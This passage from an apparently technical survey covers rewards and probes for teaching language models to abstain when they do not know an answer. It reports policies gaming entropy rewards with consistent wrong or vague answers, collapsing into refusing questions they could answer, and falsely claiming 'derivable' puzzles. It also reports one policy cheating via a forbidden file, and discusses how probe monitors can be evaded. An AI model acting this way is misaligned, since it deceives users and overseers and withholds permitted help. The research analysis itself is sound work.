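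In EMPO, each rollout's reward is the fraction of its group that gives the same answer. In the Australian example, each Canberra answer gets 0.6, each Sydney answer 0.3 and the Melbourne answer 0.1. The mean reward is 0.46 and the standard deviation 0.18, so GRPO gives them advantages of about +0.78, −0.89 and −2.0. Training makes the most common answer more common, so it would reinforce the error if that answer were Sydney.

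Zhang and colleagues recognise that a policy could exploit this reward by becoming confident in frequent but wrong answers. They therefore train only on questions whose entropy lies between two limits, excluding those whose answers are too scattered to trust and those where the model's answers already agree so closely that further training could make it overconfident. But a question on which a false answer has a 6–3 majority can still fall between the limits, so EMPO could reinforce that answer.

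EMPO nevertheless worked well in its main experiments. Across five mathematics tests, it raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 30.7% to 48.1%, compared with 46.8% for GRPO with an answer key. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, it raised Qwen2.5-7B from 32.1% to 50.1%, compared with 54.5% for GRPO.

Much of this improvement probably came from using existing abilities more reliably. Five worked examples in the prompt, with no training, raised the same Qwen2.5-7B model to 46.8% on MMLU-Pro. With many attempts per question, the untrained mathematics model caught up with the trained one. The method also needed a starting model whose answers already agreed somewhat. Llama 3 base models were too inconsistent for training to converge, so Zhang and colleagues had to start from versions already trained to follow instructions.

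### When agreement rises and accuracy falls

Other researchers reward agreement by majority vote, so that a rollout earns 1 if it gives the group's most common answer and 0 otherwise. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes such a training loop, in which the votes that serve as labels change as the model changes. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that such a reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

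Several experiments show what this can do to accuracy:

- In *From the Inside Out* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B trained by majority vote on the 2024 AIME. Agreement rose much faster than under training with an answer key and soon reached its limit, while accuracy stopped improving at around step 125.
- *Co-rewarding* (2025) trained three Qwen models on MATH by majority vote, and the accuracy of the votes eventually fell sharply in all of them.
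- *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-1.5B's reward on science questions shot up and its performance then declined. Among the models and subjects tested, only a mathematics model training on mathematics remained stable.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a model gives the same answer to every problem. Semantic entropy is then zero on every question, so a label based on it would mark every question as known. The paper attributes this collapse partly to interactions between questions, because an update that makes an answer more likely on one question can make it more likely on others. In its experiments, collapse was more severe with larger training sets and higher-entropy starting models. In its simulations, models that were confident at the start never collapsed.

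How often these rewards fail is still in dispute. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared a range of rewards that models derive from their own confidence or agreement. Performance rose and then fell under all of them, and the timing depended more on the starting model than on the details of the method. The paper concludes that such rewards strengthen the model's existing preferences, which helps when the answers it is confident in tend to be correct and does great harm when they don't. But training on small, specialised datasets avoided collapse, even when all of the model's initial preferences were wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), which studies when majority votes can replace checked answers, also calls the question unsettled.

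These experiments didn't reward abstention, so they can't show how often a policy would exploit an entropy label. They do show that agreement among a model's answers can stop tracking accuracy once the reward depends on that agreement. After training, a model can consistently give the same wrong answer to a question it used to answer inconsistently because it didn't know the answer.

### How a policy could exploit an entropy label

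If training rewards the policy for abstaining when its current answers have high entropy and for answering when they have low entropy, the policy can earn full reward by settling on one answer to each question, even if that answer is wrong. Majority-vote training has already produced this behaviour without any abstention reward.

A policy can also lower entropy by giving vague answers. If asked for a stranger's birthday, it could say "some time in spring" in every rollout. All the answers would fall into one group, but none would help the user. A weak grouping model makes this easier because it may also merge answers that differ. Zhang and colleagues first used DeBERTa to group free-form answers in EMPO and ran into frequent reward hacking, which they blame on poor grouping. They don't describe what the policy did. Training succeeded after they switched to a 1.5-billion-parameter model built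 to check whether two answers are equivalent.

If abstaining earns more reward than answering, a policy can raise its entropy by giving different answers and marking them as uncertain. An and Xu observed something close to this when they removed the reward for correct answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then abstained on almost every question in TriviaQA, because wrong answers marked "unsure" earned the confidence reward. Their choice of training questions probably contributed. When ten answers have an entropy above 1, at least four of them are in groups of fewer than five, and often all ten are. Early in training, "unsure" would therefore have earned the confidence reward more often than "sure".

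Abstentions complicate the calculation too. If a model responds "I don't know" in all ten rollouts, the responses share one meaning, so their entropy is zero, and under EMPO each would receive the maximum reward. If the program leaves abstentions out, a group with nine abstentions and one answer also has an entropy of zero, because there is no other answer to compare it with. A trainer could avoid this by measuring entropy on separate rollouts in which the model has to answer.

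### Frozen models and answer keys

Tjandra and colleagues measured entropy once, on a frozen copy of the original model, so the policy could not improve its own labels by repeating itself or varying its answers. But labels fixed this way go out of date as the model learns, and they preserve the original model's consistent mistakes. If Llama had repeatedly given the same false answer to a training question, the method would have trained it to give that answer again.

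Safeguards that still rely on the changing policy have a similar limit. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes methods that filter unreliable majorities or intervene when correct answers start to disappear from the vote. These methods reduce the tendency to confirm errors, but the reward still depends on the model's own distribution of answers.

*SEED-GRPO* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) rewards correct answers using an answer key, which provides evidence from outside the model, and uses semantic entropy only to make smaller updates on uncertain questions. A policy therefore can't earn reward simply by giving consistent answers. However, the method doesn't reward abstention, and semantic entropy may have only a slight effect on the updates. By default, the advantage is reduced linearly with a sensitivity of 0.02, which would mean a reduction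 of at most 2% if the multiplier is one minus the scaled entropy.

Its entropy formula is also unusual because it averages −log P(c) over the groups instead of weighting each group by its size. If P(c) is each group's share of ten answers, a 9–1 split gets an entropy of 1.20 and a 5–5 split gets 0.69. One stray answer can therefore make a nearly unanimous model look less certain than an evenly divided one. The standard formula gives 0.33 for the 9–1 split and 0.69 for the 5–5 split.

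An and Xu's reward for correct answers gives only partial protection. When the policy sometimes succeeds, it has an incentive to find the correct answer, which earns four times as much as a matching confidence mark. When it never succeeds, only the confidence reward remains. Ten rollouts that give the same false answer marked "sure" then earn exactly as much as ten that give different false answers marked "unsure". The reward therefore doesn't favor admitting ignorance over being confidently wrong on the questions where abstention matters most.

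A trainer with an answer key can estimate the success probability directly, without entropy. Entropy is more useful for sorting the all-fail groups, which can't be told apart using the key alone. Eight different wrong answers to a question with a single short answer suggest guessing, while eight copies of the same wrong answer are a reason to check the key before rewarding abstention. KARL and REIN give both groups the same label.

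## Probes of internal states as labels

Measuring semantic entropy or a success rate takes several rollouts per question. A probe needs only one pass of the question through the network and gives its estimate before the model starts to answer. It would therefore produce ignorance labels with little compute, but what the estimate means depends on what the researcher trained the probe to predict.

### How to build a probe

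Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, built probes for six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They put trivia questions through each model and recorded its activations, the list of numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next, at the last token of the question. The model then answered at a temperature of zero, and the researchers checked the answer against the key. They averaged the activations for the questions that the model answered correctly, did the same for the others, and subtracted one average from the other:

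w = μ(correct) − μ(wrong).

A new question with activations h gets the score

(h − m) · w / |w|,

where m is the midpoint between the two averages. A high score means that the activations resemble those that preceded correct answers. The researchers tried a range of layers and kept the one that separated the two groups best, which usually lay between the middle and the end of the network. They then tested the probe on questions that they had not used to build it. About 160 labelled questions were enough for a working probe, and 2,560 did as well as the full 48,540.

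A probe can also use the activations from a question and an answer together. Ye and colleagues paired each question with one correct answer and one incorrect answer, preferably one the model generated itself. They recorded the activations at the end of each question-answer pair. For each layer, they fitted a logistic regression, a standard classifier that gives each activation a weight and returns a probability.

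What a probe measures depends on the examples it learns to contrast. In *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues computed the average difference between Gemma-2-2B's activations for a question followed by its correct answer and for the same question with no answer. Using this direction to choose among the options in a science test gave the right answer only 27.6% of the time, because the direction mainly reflected the presence of an answer. Using a direction from wrong answers to correct ones raised accuracy to 66.5%. The paper also appears under the title *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, so its larger claims for such directions may not hold.

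### What the probe predicts

Probes that researchers describe as detecting ignorance have at least three different targets.

| Probe | What it reads | Label it learns from | What the label leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success probe | A question | Whether the model's own answers matched the key | Why the model failed |
| Truth probe | A question and an answer | Whether that answer is correct | Whether the model would produce the correct answer |
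| Answerability probe | A question, sometimes with a passage | Whether the information given is enough | Whether the model can answer |

An example in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) shows how answerability can differ from ignorance. A passage says that Norman architecture came after Anglo-Saxon and before Early Gothic, and the question asks what came after Early Gothic. The dataset labels this question unanswerable because the passage doesn't contain the answer, but a model might know it from training.

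A success probe comes closest to what an abstention reward needs. Kadavath and others trained an early version in their 2022 paper *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. It estimated P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues later ran a similar test on open models, partly because, they say, the earlier work used proprietary models and released no code.

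### Labels that come from failure

A success probe is limited by its labels. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) sampled 5 or 50 answers to each mathematics or coding problem, depending on the model, and trained probes to predict the share of correct answers, whether the most common of five answers was correct, or whether any of five was correct. A probe trained on the last label predicts when all five answers will be marked wrong. It can't show that missing knowledge is the cause, because its training data doesn't distinguish missing knowledge from a narrow search or a faulty answer key.

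A probe trained on rollout results reduces the effect of luck. A question with a success probability of 0.2 fails five times in a row about 33% of the time. If the training data contain many similar questions, some will have failed all five attempts and others won't, so the probe will learn to give them a middling score. Its estimate for one question can therefore be more accurate than an estimate from that question's few rollouts alone.

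Pooling questions doesn't help when failures have a regular cause, because the probe can learn to predict those failures too. For example, the token limit might cut off every long solution, or the checker might reject every answer written as a fraction. Isolated errors in the answer key are less of a problem, because they give the probe no pattern to learn. If the probe predicts success on a question whose rollouts all fail, that is a reason to check the answer key.

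Abstentions can make a probe's labels more circular. Some of the models Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested occasionally said "I don't know" without permission, and the probe gave those questions its lowest scores. The researchers take this as a sign that the probe also measures confidence. But they had counted such responses as wrong when they built the probe, so it may partly have learned to predict the abstention itself. If a trainer kept refitting such a probe on a policy that abstained more and more, each abstention would be treated as further evidence that the policy should abstain.

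A probe can be trained without an answer key if it learns to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness. According to *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), Kossen and colleagues introduced semantic entropy probes in 2024. They measured the semantic entropy of several sampled answers and trained a linear probe to predict it from the activations, so that later questions needed no sampling. But semantic entropy is low when a model gives the same false answer every time, so the probe misses these errors too.

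### Accuracy and transfer

Researchers usually score a success probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random question the model answers correctly above one it answers wrongly, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table shows the range of AUROCs across the six models that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested. They trained the probe and a competing classifier, which saw only a numerical summary of the question's text, on TriviaQA. They also asked each model to state its confidence as a percentage.

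| Test questions | Probe | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

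On TriviaQA, the text classifier beat the probe for five of the six models, so a good probe score there doesn't show that the activations contain information about the model beyond what the question reveals. The probe did better than the classifier on most of the new factual sets, which is stronger evidence that the activations contain such information. On GSM8K, the probe was close to chance. Probes trained on the narrower sets often failed to transfer, and their directions were mostly at right angles to each other. These probes may have learned cues that correlate with correct answers only in their own datasets.

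A probe with an AUROC of 0.8 would produce many false ignorance labels. If the scores for questions the model can and can't answer form two bell curves of equal width, and the cut-off lies halfway between them, the probe classifies about 72% of each kind correctly. If the model fails on 30% of the questions, about 47% of those labelled unknown are ones it would have answered correctly.

Training a probe on mathematics problems helps, but only when the model reasons briefly. Lugoloobi and colleagues' probe for GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, had an AUROC of 0.78 at the lowest reasoning setting, 0.70 at the middle one and 0.64 at the highest. Over the same range, the model's success rate rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. A more flexible probe recovered most of the loss at the highest setting, scoring 0.76, but scored only 0.67 at the middle one.

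We would expect this if the outcome depends on steps the model has not yet taken when the probe reads its activations. The same activations reflected how hard human students found a problem (rank correlation 0.83–0.87) much better than they reflected the model's own success rate (0.40–0.64). A trainer who used such a probe to reward abstention could teach a strong policy to decline problems that only people find hard.

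Probes that read the finished answer also have trouble with transfer. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared 19 kinds of input to such probes under the same conditions, using five models and seven datasets. Simple linear probes on raw activations were among the best when the test questions came from the training dataset. Their advantage narrowed on other datasets, especially those with a different task, such as multiple choice instead of open questions. Measures of how widely the activations spread, or of the probabilities of the most likely tokens, transferred better. Probes also learned more from labels based on a language model's judgement of each answer than from labels based on the number of words it shared with the reference answer.

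### Information that the model doesn't use

A successful probe extracts information from a model's activations, but this doesn't show that the model uses that information. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) trained linear models on a language model's activations to estimate economic statistics, often with only a few dozen labelled examples. The linear models' estimates were often more accurate than the figures the language model gave in its text.

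*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) trained a probe to predict which option a response would choose, then tested it on 155 responses that ended in a wrong option. The probe picked the correct option 70% of the time and the response's own option only 17%. When two responses to the same question chose different options, the probe did no better than chance at matching each response to its option. It seems to have read the correct answer to the question rather than the answer the response would give. As with Gekhman and colleagues' probe, a label based on this one would count many questions as known even though the model gets them wrong.

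A probe can also respond to how familiar a topic is. Because models recall popular facts better than obscure ones, a probe can do well by estimating popularity alone. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* found that models recognise a name long before they have reliable facts about its bearer. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) treats its probes as measures of familiarity, not truth, and cites evidence that activations track how often a term appeared in the training text. In one example, Mistral 7B answered that A. A. Milne, who wrote *Winnie-the-Pooh*, was born in 1892, which is ten years too late. This was among the wrong answers that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probe scored highest. A label based on familiarity would discourage abstention when the model is wrong about a familiar topic, which is also when the user is least likely to suspect an error.

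### Controls

A probe may learn the task from its labels rather than read the answer out of the activations, a risk that *Not One Belief* (2026) also notes. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to check for this. A control task assigns arbitrary but consistent labels to the same inputs, so a probe can do well only by memorising them. If a probe does nearly as well on the control task as on the real one, its success on the real task is weak evidence about what the activations encode. This is a reason to prefer small linear probes, which can memorise less.

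Another check is to measure how much the probe adds to signals that are easier to obtain. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added activations to a predictor that already used information from the model's output, and the gains were small. AUROC rose by 0.002 for Qwen and 0.004 for Llama on a task about whether identifiers existed in a database, and by 0.03 and 0.06 on multiple-choice questions.

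*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tested whether success probes merely detect dates. Many test sets mix easy questions about the past with questions about events after the model's training, so a probe can predict failure from a recent year in the question. Kazei added obscure questions about earlier events, such as who won the Oscar for best actor in 1968, and compared each probe with classifiers given only features of the question. For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe predicted correctness 2.4 percentage points better than the best of these classifiers on the whole set, but 2.5 points worse on the obscure questions. For Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, the probe had an advantage of 21–25 points on two public question sets, and most of its signal transferred to a new dataset. One possible reason is that Llama's developers had trained it to decline questions that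 it tended to answer wrongly.

Transfer tests can show whether two probes with the same name measure the same thing. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, trained answerability probes on each of six datasets and tested them on the others without refitting. AUROC was 0.77–0.97 between two sets of mathematics problems with missing information, and 0.77–0.90 between two sets of passages that lacked the answer. But probes trained on questions nobody can answer, such as "Did we invent math or discover it?", scored about 0.995 on their own dataset and only 0.46–0.57 on one of the mathematics sets.

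Differences in wording explain part of that near-perfect score. The answerable questions came from existing trivia sets, and other people had written the unanswerable ones, so a classifier that used only the words in each question reached 0.94. When Kamiński and colleagues removed the part of the activations that the words could predict, transfer to the mathematics set improved clearly in three of six models. They therefore leave open whether models represent the two kinds of unanswerable question separately. They also used the probes to decide which individual questions a model should abstain on. This worked better than no intervention but worse than a one-line instruction to abstain when unsure.

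The most direct check is to change the activations and see what happens. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copied activations from a run in which a model reasoned step by step into a run in which it answered directly. On average, 17% of the copied states recovered the answer in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Recovering the answer this way shows that the model can use what the copied state contains.

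Kazei tested what a refusal probe had detected by pushing Qwen3-1.7B's activations towards refusal on questions the model had answered wrongly. Every response then began like a refusal, but only about a third became one. Forcing the model to start with the same words, without changing its activations, gave the same result. Pushing the activations in the opposite direction turned most refusals into invented answers and left correct answers intact. The direction controls how a response begins, not whether the model knows the fact. Using the probe's score as an ignorance label would therefore mostly reward the policy for declining where it already tended to decline.

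### Rewarding a policy with a probe

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) avoid this circularity by taking their labels from outside the model. They wanted Gemma-3-12B-IT to correct or withdraw false claims in long answers about subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, picked out the checkable claims in Gemma's answers and used web search to judge whether each was true.

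Two probes were trained to predict these judgements from Gemma's activations. A localisation probe finds the stretch of text containing a claim, and a classification probe estimates the probability that the claim is false. When that probability is high, the program shows the claim to the policy in a separate prompt. The policy chooses whether to maintain, withdraw or correct the claim and writes a suitable sentence.

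Two more probes supply the reward. One estimates whether a withdrawal properly identifies the mistake, and the other whether a correction replaces it with something true. Gemini's judgements again provided the training labels. During reinforcement learning, a frozen copy of the original Gemma processes the policy's output, and the probes run on that copy's activations. The reward is the probe's estimate multiplied by scores for legibility and relevance, which the original Gemma also provides. Calculating the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, while using Gemini with web search would have cost an estimated $344,000.

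The full system reduced false claims by 58%, but most of that reduction didn't come from changes in what the policy writes unaided:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained policy makes fewer false claims by itself | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into an answer make the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
| The corrections and withdrawals resolve the false claims they address | 13 |

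These figures also depend on sampling 32 versions of each correction and using the reward probes to choose the best. With the corrections kept out of the running answer, the total reduction was 31%. The original Gemma, with no further training, did about as well when the monitoring probes prompted it and its corrections went into the text. Much of the benefit therefore comes from monitoring the model with probes as it writes.

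The 10 points are still evidence that a probe can be a useful reward, and they didn't come from the policy saying less. Its answers averaged 63.4 checkable claims after training and 63.6 before. However, Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final evaluation. If it consistently misjudged some kind of claim, the probes could learn the mistake and the evaluation would miss it. Prasad and colleagues audited the judgements by hand to reduce this risk.

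The method rewards a policy for withdrawing a particular claim, not for answering a question with "I don't know". The source of the labels is its most useful feature for abstention, because a grader with web search can establish that a claim is false without relying on the policy's failures.

### Errors and drift

Reinforcement learning can exploit a probe's errors even if nobody tampers with the probe. If a probe gives high scores to some kind of false correction, perhaps because it sounds specific, the policy will receive more reward for writing corrections of that kind. In Prasad and colleagues' tests on the trained policy's answers, 85% of the claims that the monitoring probes flagged were false, but the probes caught only 56% of all false claims. A policy rewarded only for avoiding flags could have gained by making its false claims more like the 44% that the probes missed. The researchers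 didn't train against these monitoring probes.

The policy's activations can also change so that an old probe no longer fits them. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probe performance fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training. A linear map fitted between the old and new activations restored performance in all nine cases without new labels, so the information was still present.

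Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, show that a probe's ranking can stay accurate after its cut-off stops working. They trained models on logic puzzles in Datalog, where a goal either follows from given facts and rules or doesn't. The reward gave some credit for answering "derivable" even without a valid proof, and under some reward values the policy came to give that answer on nearly all the underivable puzzles. Before training, they had fitted a linear probe to tell derivable from underivable puzzles. They applied it unchanged to ten models that had collapsed in this way.

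The probe still ranked the puzzles well, with an AUROC of 0.92–0.99. But the scores of the underivable puzzles had moved so far towards "derivable" that the original cut-off misclassified 55–98% of them. In runs that stayed honest or became honest again, the same probe and cut-off were right 91–99.6% of the time. Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that the collapsed models still represent the truth but have stopped reporting it.

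That probe measures whether a verdict is true, not whether the model knows an answer, and it was not used in the reward. The result still matters for ignorance labels because a label needs a cut-off. A trainer who checked only the AUROC would think the probe was working while it mislabelled most of the underivable puzzles. Recalibrating the cut-off on fresh examples would fix this, but for a success probe that means sampling and grading new answers, which is the work the probe was supposed to avoid.

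*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that training a model against a probe can make the probe unreliable. This seems less likely when the probe reads a frozen model's activations, because the policy can then change its score only by changing its text. Prasad and colleagues found that their reward probes selected equally good corrections whether the probes read the frozen model's activations or the trained policy's. They compared the two in a single training run and warn that longer optimisation might change the result.

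*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence from a number puzzle in which Qwen3.5-9B could cheat by opening a forbidden file. Under ordinary GRPO, the policy soon cheated every time. When the reward included a penalty based on a probe of a frozen model's activations, cheating almost disappeared and honest solutions rose to at least 96%. Replacing the probe with a random direction had no such effect. After training, a probe fitted on the original policy's activations still detected forbidden file access with a balanced accuracy of 0.87–0.90, down from 0.98, and a newly fitted probe scored at least 0.97. Using a frozen model also gave good results in training models to avoid harmful answers.

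Unlike a forbidden file access, a false birthday can look the same in the rollout as a true one. A frozen copy of the policy that reads the rollout can recognise the error only if its activations contain some information about the right date, and it may misjudge a date that the policy has learned since the copy was made. If the frozen copy reads only the question, the policy can't influence the score, because it doesn't write the question. But the label then goes out of date as the policy learns, like any other label fixed before training.

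## Rewards that need no label for ignorance

A trainer can avoid labelling questions. Under the ternary reward, "unknown" means only that the policy's probability of answering correctly is below Chow's threshold, λ/(1 + λ), which the designer sets by choosing the penalty for a mistake.

### Ternary rewards in practice

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the simplest version, with λ = 1 and ordinary GRPO. They trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG's test questions, with retrieved documents in the prompt.

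| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| Ternary reward | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |

Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, the ternary reward halved the errors but lowered the rate of correct answers by 3.7 points. On a subset of questions that almost no method could answer, the policy abstained 84.5% of the time and gave wrong answers to the rest.

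Wei and colleagues also tested whether adding an ignorance label would help. Before training, they sampled 256 answers to each question and labelled the question unknown if none was correct. An abstention on those questions then earned +1, and any other response earned −1. They scored each model by subtracting its percentage of wrong answers from its percentage of correct ones. Adding the label to a right-or-wrong reward raised the average score over four test sets from 4.5 to 11.7, but adding it to the ternary reward lowered the average from 25.6 to 23.2.

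Wei and colleagues suggest that the label went out of date as the model learned. Another possible explanation is how GRPO computes advantages. In a group of only abstentions and errors, rewards of +1 and −1 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0 and −1. The label can therefore change the update only when the group contains a correct rollout, and the reward then penalises that rollout as heavily as an error.

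Mohamadi and colleagues call their version Reinforced Hesitation and train a separate model for each value of λ. They use Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table shows Qwen3.5-4B's results on the two hardest levels of MATH.

| Penalty λ | Answer threshold | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Share of attempts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
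| 1 | 0.50 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

The first increase in λ, to 1, removed almost half of the errors and lowered correct answers by less than one point. The last increase, from 5 to 10, lowered errors by only another 2.5 points but correct answers by 19 points.

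Some of that loss was unnecessary even by the reward's own standard. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the solver must work out which characters always lie and which always tell the truth. They list three puzzles that the λ = 0 model solved at least 98% of the time. The λ = 10 model abstained on 69–78% of its attempts at these puzzles, although it was right every time it answered.

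Training one model for all penalties worked poorly here, though it would be more convenient. When the researchers put the penalty in the prompt and varied it during training, the abstention rate on MATH differed by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 across the separate models.

### Why a sound incentive can lead to constant abstention

A policy that maximised the ternary reward would answer exactly the questions above the threshold, but training doesn't always find that policy. At λ = 20, Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle model abstained on everything. Gao and colleagues attributed the early collapses they saw to the many groups that contain only errors and abstentions. Che and colleagues explain why a collapsed policy has such trouble recovering.

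Suppose the policy answers a question with probability σ(v), where v is a number that the network computes and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Let m be the expected reward for answering, p(1 + λ) − λ, and let β be the strength of the penalty for drifting from the base model, where v had the value v₀. The combined push on v is

σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) × [m − β(v − v₀)].

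In the brackets, the reward term pushes towards answering when m is positive and the drift penalty pulls v back towards v₀, as the designer intends. The factor in front multiplies both terms. It is 0.25 when the policy answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time. Once a policy has almost stopped answering, the reward therefore hardly pushes it to start again, and the penalty hardly pulls it back towards the base model.

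This would do little harm if each question had its own v, because v would never decrease for the questions worth answering. But in a network, questions share parameters, so an update on one changes the others. Che and colleagues show that collapse requires this sharing, through a signal with a limited range. It also requires that the policy be able to abstain during training, and that answering every question lose reward on average.

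If λ = 4.5 and half the questions have a success probability of 0.9 and half 0.2, answering earns +0.45 on the easier half and −3.4 on the harder half, or about −1.5 on average. An update shared across all questions therefore makes the policy less likely to answer either kind. In a simulation with these values, the best possible policy answered up to 47% of the questions, depending on how well its internal signal separated the two kinds, while the trained policy answered none. With λ = 1, the average is +0.1 and this collapse does not occur. The collapse can be hard to notice because the average reward rises from a negative value towards zero, which looks like progress.

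Che and colleagues reproduced this in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model that stopped answering questions it could still get right 94–97% of the time. To find the cause, they repeated the training without the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else. In all three runs, the median probability of answering the easier questions stayed at 1. A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, stayed collapsed for about 6,000 steps, and then recovered on most of the questions.

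The researchers built their training mixtures so that answering everything would lose reward, and their policy had to use its first token to choose between answering and refusing. They didn't test a policy that can reason first and then abstain in its own words, as most models in this literature do. They suggest that TruthRL avoided collapse because answering everything may not have lost reward on its training data. The test results fit this explanation. With retrieved documents, Llama began with more correct answers than wrong ones on CRAG and ended up abstaining on 24% of questions. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, Llama began with more wrong answers than correct ones, and the fixed ternary reward led it to abstain on more than half of the questions.

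### How normalisation can erase the penalty

Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels the size of the penalty when only one rollout in a group answers. Suppose seven of eight rollouts abstain and the eighth gives a wrong answer. With λ = 4.5, the mean reward is −0.56 and the standard deviation is 1.49, so the wrong answer has an advantage of −2.65. With λ = 1, the advantage is still −2.65. A correct answer in the same position has an advantage of +2.65. In general, a lone answer in a group of G has an advantage of √(G − 1) if it is correct and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong.

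Wrong answers then count no more than correct ones, so the update favours answering whenever p is above 0.5. Even if the designer chose λ = 4.5 to set the threshold at 0.82, the threshold is 0.5 on any question the policy answers less than about once per group of rollouts. If p is 0.7, the policy learns to abstain more when it answers often and to answer more when it answers rarely. Che and colleagues calculate that it settles at about one answer per group, so the group size determines how often it abstains.

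Dr. GRPO avoids this distortion but can still collapse, and DAPO's resampling doesn't prevent a collapse either. Resampling updates the policy more strongly per training step, but only because each step uses more rollouts. With λ = 1, the threshold is 0.5 with or without the division, so the division didn't hurt TruthRL.

### When an unchecked claim competes with a checked one

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov study a wider class of rewards that includes the ternary reward. A policy can make a claim that no checker can verify, which always pays b, or it can attempt something checkable, which pays r if it succeeds. If attempts succeed with probability p, they pay pr on average. GRPO compares rollouts within a group, so without the division by the standard deviation, a group that contains both kinds of response favours attempts on average when

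pr/b > 1.

For abstention, the claim that always earns a reward is "I don't know". Adding λ to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged and gives b = λ for an abstention, r = 1 + λ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The condition then becomes p > λ/(1 + λ), where p is the model's average success rate before training. A ratio below 1 therefore means that answering everything would lose reward, which is one of Che and colleagues' conditions for collapse.

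In code, similarly, a model that calls a program buggy can supply an input on which the program fails, and a test can confirm it. A model that calls a program correct can't prove this with tests, so the reward in these experiments gave b for "correct" without testing the program. The Datalog puzzles imitate this situation, with a reward of b for "derivable" without a valid proof, and r for "underivable" with a valid list of everything that follows from the facts and rules.

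Bottman and Oblomkov trained models on both sides of the predicted threshold. They counted a run as honest if the model gave the honest verdict on at least 60% of the underivable puzzles or buggy programs at the last evaluation, and as collapsed if it did so on at most 20%. For abstention, they instead measured the share of problems the model attempted, so collapse there means that the model falsely claimed ignorance.

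| Task and starting model | p before training | Nearest pr/b at which every run collapsed | Nearest pr/b at which every run stayed honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, two-level proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The same, after extra training | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Datalog, three-level proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| The same, after extra training | 0.77 | No run collapsed | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
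| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Abstention, GSM8K | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse. The evidence is weaker than the table may suggest, because each entry rests on one to four runs and some of the gaps are wide. For abstention, the ratios correspond to penalties of 9 and 3. The model kept answering at a penalty of 3, slightly above the predicted limit of p/(1 − p), or about 2.3.

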